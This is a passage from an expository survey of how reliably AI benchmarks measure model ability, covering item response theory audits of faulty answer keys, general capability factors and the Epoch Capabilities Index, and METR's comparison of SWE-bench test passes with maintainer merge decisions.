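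Truong and colleagues show that if all items measure one ability and discriminate equally, success on any item should correlate positively with success on every other, so negative correlations are suspicious. They applied this test to nine benchmarks, using results from 40 to 91 models on each, and had reviewers examine the 50 most suspicious items per benchmark. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of those items were flawed. In GSM8K, the reviewer found 16 faulty items that an earlier audit had missed. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, ranked third from last on GSM8K before revision and second after it.

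Many of GSM8K's faults were in the scoring rather than the questions. For example, the scoring program accepted "$7" for one problem but rejected "$7.00." The pattern of results revealed this fault, which no one could have found by reading the questions and the answer key.

The largest of these audits is by Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. They tested 114 models on seven benchmarks, most of which ask a model to pick the better of several responses. They used a four-parameter formula,

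$$P(\text{correct}) = c + (d-c)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

in which *c* is the success rate of a very weak model and *d* that of a very strong one. They fitted each item twice, once with *d* = 1, so that the strongest models nearly always match the key, and once with *d* = 0, so that they almost never do. If the second version fitted better, they flagged the item.

This method flagged 874 of 19,164 items. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95% had a wrong key, leaving aside items with no single best answer. Of all flagged items, 81% either had a wrong key or were a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the others. These figures depend on the judgment of GPT-5.4, which reviewed models' arguments on both sides. Since GPT-5.4 is a strong model, it may share the errors of the strong models whose disagreement led to the flags. Land and Bikel found that removing its answers from the analysis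 changed almost nothing, but they acknowledge that this doesn't rule out errors common to all the models.

The method also needs many models. It was right about 98% of the 100 most suspicious items when it used all 114 models, 90% with 29, and 71% with seven. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations.

Items that every model answers the same way can't be analyzed like this, because there are no differences to explain. Land and Bikel set aside 1,685 such items. On 27 of them, every model's answer differed from the key, which is a reason to check the key, though you don't need statistical theory to notice it.

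Wrong keys can also help expose contamination. One model, trained to rate other models' responses, agreed with 78% of the keys the audit flagged on those tasks, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have included the benchmark's answers, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to this kind of test. Land and Bikel couldn't tell which, because the training data are not public.

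### BSDProbe

*Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, September 2026) describes BSDProbe, a method that uses far fewer models but questions them repeatedly. It ranks six models by their accuracy on a benchmark and collects 20 responses from each model to every item. If the more accurate models succeed less often on an item, by more than chance would plausibly explain, the method flags that item for review.

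One GSM8K problem shows the pattern. Vince staples 30 reports every 15 minutes from 8 AM to 11 PM, which makes 1,800 reports. The answer key has 360 because the problem's author calculated as if Vince stopped at 11 AM. Six models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series, ordered from weakest to strongest, matched the key 6, 19, 3, 0, 0 and 0 times out of 20. The three strongest answered 1,800 every time.

Hu and colleagues ran the method on six benchmarks with three sets of models: Qwen3, the older Qwen2.5 series, and a mix from several developers. MATH consists of competition problems, while PopQA and TriviaQA ask short factual questions.

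| Benchmark | Flagged with Qwen3 | Flagged with Qwen2.5 | Flagged with mixed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56% | 48% | 58% |
| MMLU | 32% | 27% | 31% |
| TriviaQA | 25% | 26% | 37% |
| PopQA | 20% | 20% | 27% |
| GSM8K | 9% | 4% | 28% |
| MATH | 8% | 4% | 7% |

A flag means that these six models didn't line up on that item in their usual order, so the flags don't show that half of GPQA is broken. A wrong key can cause a flag, but so can a weaker model that happens to know a particular fact, or an error in the scoring software. In the MATH example that Hu and colleagues describe, the benchmark's own solution correctly gives 6, but their software had extracted 12 as the key. They confirm one fault per benchmark as an illustration and don't report what share of the flagged items were faulty.

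GPQA's high rate is probably due largely to its difficulty. The three weakest Qwen2.5 models scored 25%, 25% and 29%, where chance is 25%. A model that is guessing may still choose the same option nearly every time it is given a particular question. If that option is right, the weak model will beat a stronger one that chooses a plausible wrong answer. The reversal then looks very convincing after twenty repetitions, although nothing is wrong with the question.

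The larger audit supports this reading. Land and Bikel looked for a reversal across 114 models instead of six, and flagged only 6 of 165 items (4%) on GPQA Diamond, a selection of the benchmark's better-checked questions. They treated all six as false alarms because experts had validated the questions, and suggested that strong models had converged on a plausible wrong answer. However, they didn't have experts recheck the items, and Hu and colleagues found a faulty question in GPQA's main set that lists 200 mL twice among its options, with only one marked correct.

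The choice of models also matters, as GSM8K's range from 4% to 28% shows. When Hu and colleagues kept the weakest and strongest Qwen3 models but only one of the four in between, the method's decision stayed the same for only 66% to 76% of GPQA's items. BSDProbe is a reasonable way to decide which questions to read first, but its flag rates shouldn't be used to compare the quality of benchmarks.

### What the estimates depend on

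An item's difficulty and discrimination depend on the models that supplied the results as well as on the item's text. Translating items is one way to test how stable these values are. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that items kept their order of difficulty moderately well across languages, with average correlations of about 0.5 on MGSM and MMLU. Discrimination was much less stable, which is a problem because the weights are based on it.

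A large sample of models can also be less varied than it looks. The 1,000 models in the MMLU analysis included only 869 distinct ones, from about 50 combinations of model family and size. Estimates also go out of date as models improve. If none of the original models could solve an item, their results don't show whether it is slightly too hard for them or almost impossible. Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the estimates regularly, because a model stronger than all the earlier ones would soon reach a group of items whose difficulties haven't been distinguished.

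The items in turn determine what *θ* measures. An item gets a high discrimination when models that succeed on it also tend to succeed on the others, so the weights favor whatever most of the items have in common. Hofmann and colleagues saw this when they fitted a single ability to all six benchmarks. During training, the model Amber became less truthful and its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell, but its estimated ability rose because the weights emphasized the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend and played down the rest. The researchers went back to estimating a separate ability for each benchmark. That avoids this problem, but a single benchmark can also mix several abilities.

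A good statistical fit doesn't show what the questions measure. The MMLU difficulty estimates were almost perfectly repeatable, but the researchers could explain little of why some questions were harder for models than others. A small language model that read the questions and answer options could predict only about 13% of the variation in difficulty. Shortcuts could produce equally stable estimates. If stronger models are also better at exploiting clues in the answer options, or have memorized more of the test, the compromised questions will appear to discriminate sharply between strong and weak models, and a weighted score will count them more heavily than the sound ones.

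## Does one overall number stand for one ability?

A benchmark score could reflect one ability or combine several. A decathlon total ranks decathletes well even though sprinting, jumping and throwing are different abilities, while a chess rating seems to describe one skill that shows in every game. Item response theory doesn't settle the question by itself, because a program set to estimate one ability per model will produce an estimate even if the items draw on several. Researchers have to add a second ability to the analysis and see whether it explains anything that the first doesn't.

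### Inside MMLU

MMLU's makers divided its subjects into broad fields, including STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain used this division to test whether the benchmark measures one ability. For each of their 1,000 open-weight models, which anyone can download, they estimated two abilities instead of one, the first measured only by the 3,153 STEM items and the second only by the other 10,889. If both groups of items drew on the same ability, the two estimated abilities would correlate at 1. The estimated correlation was 0.965, and the analysis put the probability that the true correlation was above 0.99 at essentially zero.

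Paquin and Jain conclude that MMLU mixes separable abilities, and that its total mainly reflects how well a model retrieves facts, not how well it reasons. Their result shows that the two abilities aren't identical, but they are very close. If we picked two models at random, the one that was better at STEM would also be better at the other subjects about 92% of the time, assuming that abilities follow a bell curve. Using two abilities instead of one also improved predictions of 703,696 answers that the researchers had hidden from the program. With that many answers, even a tiny improvement is statistically clear, and this one raised the probability given to the actual result by only about 0.03% on average.

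The correlation may still overstate how closely reasoning and recall go together, because STEM is a poor stand-in for reasoning. College biology is a STEM subject that takes a lot of memory, while formal logic is nearly all reasoning but falls outside STEM. Mixing reasoning and recall in both groups would make the two abilities look more alike. For the same reason, the split between STEM and other subjects can't show that MMLU mostly measures retrieval.

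The audit's second argument is about what makes questions hard. Paquin and Jain measured nine features of each question's text, including how many reasoning steps it seemed to require and how rare its words were. Together these explained only 3.6% of the variation in difficulty. Under the strictest test, only named entities, such as people, places and dates, clearly worked differently in the two groups. They were associated with harder questions in STEM but not elsewhere. Even a large difference of this kind wouldn't prove that there are two abilities. Long sentences might make history questions harder without affecting physics questions, and the same students could still come top in both. Paquin and Jain accept that their finding about questions doesn't establish a difference in what the models can do.

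Paquin and Jain also calculated that someone who wanted the 50 best models for STEM work and took the top 50 on the MMLU total would miss 11 of the right ones (22%). Some of this mismatch could be noise, because the STEM ranking is based on fewer questions. When they replaced the STEM items with the same number of random items, 14.4% of the models changed. When they used random sets of 19 whole subjects, as many as STEM has, the figure was 22.4%. The user would still miss those models, but nearly any 19 subjects would produce a similar mismatch. Paquin and Jain treat the 22% as a practical warning and not as separate evidence for two abilities.

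The total describes most of these models well, since the two abilities were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other for 83.5% of them. The exceptions tended to be models tuned for reasoning, such as Qwen2-72B, which was 0.88 standard deviations better at STEM. A buyer with mathematical work would most want to find these models, but the total understates their ability in STEM.

### Reasoning and safety

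A larger split appears when researchers analyze tests of different kinds together. *BenchMIRT*, published in September 2026 by the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), analyzed the results of 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks test general reasoning, and ten belong to a suite of safety tests. The program estimated several abilities at once, without any information about what each benchmark was meant to measure. It found two main dimensions, which matched safety and general reasoning, and the same two appeared when the researchers repeated the analysis from scratch.

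Some tests fit better with the other group. Scores on BBQ, which checks whether models rely on social stereotypes, tracked reasoning scores much more closely than safety scores. One BBQ question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber. To answer it, a model has to avoid assumptions about age and keep track of who did what. A low BBQ score may therefore reflect errors in following the scenario rather than reliance on stereotypes.

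Scores on WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, also correlated with reasoning, but negatively, because the test counts refusing or failing to supply the knowledge as the desired result. If a developer averaged WMDP with other safety tests, a model could look safer just by being less capable.

Items within a single benchmark can also measure different things. WildJailbreak contains harmful requests, which a model should refuse, and harmless ones that resemble them, which it should answer. Results on the harmful requests correlated with safety, while results on the harmless ones correlated more with reasoning. In HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests, items asking for copyrighted material such as song lyrics correlated much less with safety than the other items did. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) also found that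 one factor fits HarmBench poorly, but couldn't establish what the additional dimensions represent.

The split between safety and reasoning fits Harding and Sharadin's view that training a model to refuse requests leaves its abilities intact. The number of dimensions depends on which benchmarks are included. Ai2 chose two families of benchmarks and found two dimensions, so its result doesn't show that reasoning is a single ability. A combined score for these 16 benchmarks would still be hard to interpret, because a model strong in safety and weak in reasoning could get the same total as a model with the opposite strengths.

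### What a general factor is

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He proposed that all the tests draw on one general intelligence, *g*. AI benchmarks show the same pattern. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between benchmarks, which are 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (One passage on Epoch AI's page swaps these two figures.) If scores roughly follow a bell curve, two benchmarks in the same category typically put about 20% of model pairs in opposite orders, and two in different categories about 25%.

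The small difference between those figures makes it hard to say that a mathematics benchmark measures mathematics in particular. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) explains that two tests of one ability should agree with each other, and more than they agree with tests of something else. If a mathematics benchmark agreed just as well with a history quiz, the scores would give us no reason to believe in a separate mathematical ability. Epoch AI's figures give some reason, but not much, and some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common.

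Researchers often use *principal component analysis* to measure how much the scores have in common. They start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and usually rescale the columns so that each has the same spread. The first principal component is the weighted total of the columns that varies most from model to model. The second captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

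With two benchmarks that correlate positively, the first component is simply their sum and the second is their difference. With *K* benchmarks that all correlate equally at *r*, the first component accounts for this share of the variation:

$$\text{share} = \frac{1+(K-1)r}{K}$$

The first component would account for 20% of the variance in scores on five unrelated benchmarks, and 77% on five that correlate at 0.71. When every benchmark has a similar positive weight in that component, researchers call it a *general factor*. But its share of the variance depends only on the number of tests and their correlation. A large share means that the scores rise and fall together, and it doesn't explain why.

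Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether one overall score reflects one ability. Some took *g*, the general factor in test scores, to be a real mental capacity. Godfrey Thomson objected in 1916 that overlap between tests would produce the same correlations. Suppose there are 100 independent skills, and each test draws on 70 of them at random. Two tests will share about 49 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 49/70, or 0.7. The first principal component of ten such tests would account for 73% of the variation in scores, even though no general ability exists.

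### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index turns the general factor into a published score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed its method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to compare models released far apart. Such models have seldom been tested on the same benchmarks, because benchmarks often become too easy within months or a few years. The method applies item response theory's formula for single questions to whole benchmarks, giving each benchmark its own difficulty and slope.

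Suppose model A scores 88% on an easy benchmark and model B scores 50% on a hard one. We can't compare these scores directly, but a third model took both benchmarks and scored 50% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, the third model's capability equals the easy benchmark's difficulty and is 2 units below the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is 2 units harder. Model A is 2 units above the easy benchmark and B is level with the hard one, so the index would give them the same capability. Difficulty had no effect on the ranking when all models answered the same equally discriminating items. Here we need it to compare A and B because they took different benchmarks.

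The current index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Benchmarks also differ in slope, which is how sharply scores rise as a model's index rises. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. A model needs to gain about 13 points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, but about 35 to do so on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to its own difficulty, while WeirdML can separate models across a wider range.

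Ho and colleagues say that no single number can cleanly capture what a model can do, but they chose one for simplicity and to see how well it would work. They fitted an index to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short, a pattern by developer that random noise wouldn't produce.

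Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for this pattern. The first component accounted for about half the variation in scores, and its weights were all positive and fairly even. The second gave high weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or works as an agent, and negative weights to tests of video, vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on the second component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. However, this component was only just larger than random data would produce. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores with estimates based on similar models, which may have made the first component look stronger than it is.

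Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI regards the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics. It gives more weight to the large sums developers spend on specialized training data, which they would have less reason to buy if one ability governed performance on every task. But training on specialized data could also improve other abilities.

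Zhang and colleagues found that benchmarks agree more after models receive equal training. This fits the deep explanation better, because it suggests that unequal preparation hides some of what models share.

### Size as a rival explanation

Scores can correlate strongly even if the abilities behind them are separate. For example, six models might come in three sizes, with one model at each size trained mainly on mathematics and the other mainly on law.

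| Size | Trained mainly on | Mathematics score | Law score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Mathematics | 30% | 20% |
| Small | Law | 20% | 30% |
| Medium | Mathematics | 60% | 50% |
| Medium | Law | 50% | 60% |
| Large | Mathematics | 90% | 80% |
| Large | Law | 80% | 90% |

Across all six models, the mathematics and law scores correlate at 0.92, and the first principal component accounts for 96% of the variation. Yet among models of the same size, whichever is better at mathematics is always worse at law. An analyst who saw only the scores would find a strong general factor, even though training a model on one subject would not improve its performance on the other.

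The models in the MMLU audit ranged from 3.2 million to over 180 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns. A correlation of 0.965 across that range doesn't show how closely the two abilities are related in models of similar size.

Kearns examined how size affected the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 when he controlled for size. He then applied a standard factor model, which resembles principal component analysis but gives each task its own error term. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and a model's size predicted 47% of the variation in that factor. Kearns concludes that this general factor is largely a proxy for size.

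His alternative, the *structured capabilities model*, lets size influence several abilities, which then influence the scores. Like item response theory, it uses S-shaped curves instead of the standard model's straight lines. Under this model, the dominant factor disappeared, and three factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first was strongest in tasks such as counting objects and reading tables, and the second in tasks that involve sarcasm or judgments about causes. The third, found mostly in the largest models, was strongest in tasks such as keeping track of objects as people swap them.

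The curves, rather than size, seem to have broken up the general factor. Kearns also fitted a version with the curves but without size and got almost the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. Adding size did improve the model on two standard measures that weigh accuracy against complexity, so it is useful information, but it isn't needed to find the three abilities.

Kearns also tested whether the abilities could predict results on a new task. He left out one task at a time, estimated abilities from the other 18, and used the lowest 80% of scores on the omitted task to predict the rest. His model beat a method based on principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, with an average squared error of 1.16 compared with 1.47. This difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task, Temporal Sequences. The structured model is a promising way to separate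 size from ability, but the experiment doesn't show that its ability estimates predict better than principal components.

A link with size also doesn't rule out a general ability. Larger models might do better at everything because size gives them one broadly useful ability, or because it gives them room for many separate ones. Size would predict the general factor in both cases. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to improve a model at one kind of task, keep its size the same, and see whether it got better at the others.

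### Does the general factor change over time?

Release date can produce correlations, as size can, because newer models tend to be better at most things. Epoch AI warns that its own correlations depend on this. Scores on a benchmark with results from 2019 to 2025 will correlate with scores on almost any other benchmark that covers a long period, since a 2025 model scores higher than a 2019 one on nearly every test.

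Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time. He collected published scores for 39 models, of which 19 had results on all five of his main benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond. The first component accounted for 90% of the variation. He then subtracted a straight-line trend over time from each benchmark, so that the scores showed only whether a model did better or worse than expected for its date. The first component still accounted for 77%, far more than chance would produce. Steady progress therefore explains part of the general factor, but apparently not most of it.

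Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% among seven released between April and September 2024. He attributes the drop to developers starting to specialize in different directions after building larger versions of much the same design.

That may be right, but the correlations could also have dropped because the later models' scores were closer together. Removing the two small models from the six in the table above has this effect. The correlation between mathematics and law falls from 0.92 to 0.80, and the first component's share falls from 96% to 90%, although none of the remaining models has changed or specialized. Something similar may have happened in Krakauer's data, because average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, which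 left the later models less room to differ. He also doesn't report testing whether the drop is larger than chance would produce with seven models in each group.

Krakauer sees further signs of specialization in what remains of the scores after he subtracts the general factor. These remainders were negatively correlated, at −0.24 on average, which he reads as evidence that models trade one ability for another. But the subtraction makes a result like this almost inevitable. All five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the first component, so each model's five remainders must add up to about zero. Five equally variable numbers that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −1/4, whether or not the models make any trade-offs.

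After the subtraction, MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated positively, at 0.59, and so did GSM8K and HumanEval, at 0.53. This could reflect a difference between hard reasoning and routine step-by-step work. The pattern is faint, since the second component accounted for only 7% of the variation and was never larger than chance would produce in any of Krakauer's analyses. He also reports a "rotation," a shift in which benchmarks weigh most in the general factor, and links it to models' growing use of tools. Most of the shift came from adding one model, DeepSeek V3.

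### Profiles and totals

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, a Stanford University project known as HELM, argued in 2022 for reporting many results instead of one. Its researchers tested 30 models in 16 core scenarios and, wherever possible, measured seven things in each: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. A user could then see, for example, that an accurate model was slow or overconfident.

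Later analysis gave this approach some statistical support. As Kearns recounts, Burnell and colleagues analyzed HELM results from 29 AI models and found three factors, which they named language modeling, reasoning and comprehension. But their statistical model fitted the data poorly, which is unsurprising with so few AI models. The comprehension factor also correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

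Profiles are especially important when comparing people with AI. Most people do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles but little better than chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single scale can represent both patterns. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, therefore estimates four abilities for each model and each group of people, which it calls fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. The four-ability version predicted held-out scores much better than a single-ability version.

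The four abilities are not firmly established. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and at first, repeated runs of the program found different sets of abilities. To make the runs agree, the researchers had to assume, among other things, that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new models usually improve on their predecessors. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The tests that best define legacy question answering were last run on models from mid-2024 or earlier, so this axis may reflect the age of the tests as much as a distinct skill.

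The main reply to HELM is that many users still need one ranking. Someone choosing a model must eventually put one first, and a researcher can't track progress over several years with tests that become too easy. HELM's own leaderboard sorted models by a single figure, the average share of other models that each one beat. A total can also contain information that its parts don't. Ho and colleagues used their index to predict models' time horizons, which are the lengths of the longest tasks the models can complete, measured by how long those tasks take a person. The index explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks that had enough data. Both the index and time horizons rise with release date, though, so the index may predict well partly because it roughly reflects how new a model is.

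A ranking also can't show how large the gaps are. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts the order Epoch AI's index gives as roughly right but argues that the distances between models come from the formula. The index assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, only shifted or stretched. Other curves can fit the scores about as well but would give different distances. So the index can support a claim that one model is more capable than another, but it is weaker evidence that progress was twice as fast this year as last.

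Any total also depends on how much each part counts. Suppose model P scores 90% on coding and 60% on law, while model Q scores 75% and 80%. With equal weights, Q wins by 77.5% to 75%. If coding counts twice as much as law, P wins by 80% to 76.7%. Neither total is more correct, because the right weights depend on the user's work. If P were better at both, it would win with any weights, and a strong general factor makes this common. In the table of six models, every large model beats every small one whatever the weights, but the order of the two large models depends on the weights.

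Evaluators can publish both an overall score and scores for individual fields instead of choosing between them. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model can get a low general score while being very capable in its own field, and it now publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall is better at mathematics than one would expect from its overall score.

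However, splitting a score by subject makes each figure less precise. If an evaluator divides 1,000 independent items equally among ten subjects, a score of 80% in one subject has a margin of error of about ±8 points, and two subjects' scores would have to differ by about 11 points before the gap was clearly more than chance. Ten subjects make 45 pairs to compare, so a profile will often seem to show strengths and weaknesses that would disappear with a new set of questions.

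## Do scores predict how well a model does real work?

*Criterion validity* is the degree to which a score predicts an outcome outside the test. An employer can check a hiring test's criterion validity by comparing applicants' scores with how well they later do the job. Researchers can do something similar with an AI model by giving it both a benchmark and real work, and having people who know the work judge how well it did the work.

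When a model scores well but works badly, either the score overstates its ability or the work needs more than that ability. Similarly, a translator who did well on a vocabulary test may translate poorly because she had seen the answers beforehand, or because she knows the words but writes clumsy sentences. Testing her on new words would show which, because she would fail if she had only memorized the answers and pass if her trouble is with sentences. But even a vocabulary test with no leaked answers wouldn't measure how well she writes.

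### Automatic tests and human reviewers

Programming allows a direct comparison, because automatic tests and people can judge the same piece of code. A patch passes SWE-bench Verified if the project's tests succeed. In a real project, a *maintainer*, someone responsible for the code, reads each proposed change and decides whether to merge it into the main version.

In a small study in August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared whether an agent's code passed tests with whether it was good enough to merge. The agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted 18 large tasks from open-source projects, for which the human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average. Its code passed the projects' tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR's reviewers judged that none of it could be merged as it stood. They estimated that a person would need just under half an hour, on average, to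 make a passing patch acceptable.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a larger study of smaller tasks, with actual maintainers as judges. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 tasks. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model wrote each patch, though they may sometimes have guessed. METR counted any patch that failed the automatic tests as rejected. OpenAI found that some of the benchmark's tests are too strict, but when maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 tasks, they found only one task where a valid patch had failed the tests.

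The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, merge rates were 24 percentage points lower than test scores with the adjustment and 35 points lower without it. Together, these gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and produced a mergeable patch on 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Based on the adjusted figures, maintainers would reject about four in ten of the patches that passed the tests, a share METR describes as "roughly half."

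METR also used the results to estimate each model's time horizon, here the length of task at which it succeeds half the time.

| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 4 Opus | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

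Claude 4.5 Sonnet leads by both standards, but GPT-5 falls from second place to a tie with the oldest model. The estimates are rough because most SWE-bench tasks take similar amounts of time, and METR trusts only the overall drop. Still, GPT-5's fall fits the reviews, in which its code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'.

### What the reviewers noticed

An automatic test runs the code on chosen inputs and checks the outputs. Two programs that behave identically get the same mark, even if one is too tangled to change later. A maintainer reads the whole patch, so she can notice both tangled code and bugs that the chosen inputs don't trigger.

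The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches contained bugs or didn't solve the reported problem. Others solved it but broke something else in the program. Still others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. When a patch passes the tests without solving the problem, the tests have mismeasured the ability they were written to check. The complaints about style are different because the model did fix the problem, but the project also needed code that other people could maintain.

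A single score doesn't show how many patches failed the tests and how many were rejected only for poor code quality, and that balance can change from one model to the next. Claude 4 Opus produced hardly more acceptable patches than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but far fewer of its patches failed the tests and many more were rejected only for poor code quality. Its test scores alone would therefore have overstated how useful it was, although they reflected an improvement that merge rates alone would not have shown.

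METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each model got one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. Researchers could test this by giving an agent the project's style rules and one round of reviewer comments. If most of the rejected patches then became acceptable, the merge rate would have understated what the model could do, though it would still describe what users got from it without that help.

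METR also found in early 2025 that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. At the time, the best models could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks on their own. METR suggests that the difference between passing tests and satisfying maintainers makes the slowdown slightly less surprising. A developer who receives code that works but isn't acceptable has to read, understand and repair it, which can take longer than writing it.

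### The cost of human judgment

Expert review is much harder to repeat than an automatic test. METR found its maintainers by writing to strangers, paid them by the hour with a bonus for good reviews, and had them review only half of the human patches to save time. It asked them to record how long each review took but doesn't report the times. An evaluator can rerun the tests overnight when a new model comes out, but maintainers have to review the new patches themselves. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and later models may do better.

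Human judges also disagree. The maintainers rejected almost a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had accepted. The artificial setting may explain some of these rejections, since the maintainers were reviewing old problems without the automatic checks they normally rely on. Much of the disagreement seems to be about finishing touches, because they rated 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. When METR applied this more lenient standard to the models too, the models still scored only about half as high as on the tests.

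The 68% is based on 47 patches, so its margin of error is about ±13 points, which METR's intervals don't include. The average adjusted merge rate would be about 41% if the true figure were 55%, and about 28% if it were 81%. Both rates are well below the models' 58% pass rate on the tests. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that the maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they accept some bad ones, the adjusted rates are too high.

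Differences between judges are harder to remove. The gap between tests and maintainers was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the larger gap for pytest could come from the project or from a strict reviewer. Scikit-learn had two reviewers, but METR divided the patches between them, so it is unknown how often they would have agreed on the same patch.

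The study can't establish whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose about 10 points a year faster than adjusted merge rates, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4 points with a standard error of 12.

### Medical knowledge and medical advice

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that compared models' medical knowledge with what people get from using them. (Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.) The researchers gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of medical situations and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Each person was randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama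 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that could use whatever sources they normally would.

The researchers also gave the situations directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group on either measure. A hospital that saw only the 94.9% score might reasonably have expected the models to help a lot.

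The models-alone condition works like the translator's fresh list of words. The models recognized these conditions when they received the full description, so lack of medical knowledge can't explain most of the gap. When talking to the models, users often left out important symptoms, and a layperson may not know which ones matter. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of the conversations, but users' final answers included one only about a third of the time. To give good advice, a model would have to ask about the missing symptoms and make the most likely explanation clear, and exam questions test neither skill.

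However, the models chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time even with all the facts, so a large part of the failure on this task came from the models themselves. Their success in naming conditions was a poor guide to whether they would tell someone to go to hospital.

Bean, Payne and colleagues found that neither standard medical questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted the failures that occurred with real people. The participants were role-playing rather than worrying about their own health, and the models were from 2024, so the exact figures may not hold for current products. But a newer model with better medical knowledge wouldn't necessarily close the gap between test scores and results with real people, since a lack of knowledge wasn't the users' main problem.

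Licensing-exam benchmarks may also mismeasure clinical ability before any patient is involved. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues argue in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) that researchers should check such benchmarks against real clinical data instead of assuming that exam questions represent clinical work. They did this in early experiments and found significant gaps. Human doctors take the same exams, but they must also complete years of supervised practice, so licensing boards don't have to rely on the exam alone.

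### The leading models at one employer's tasks

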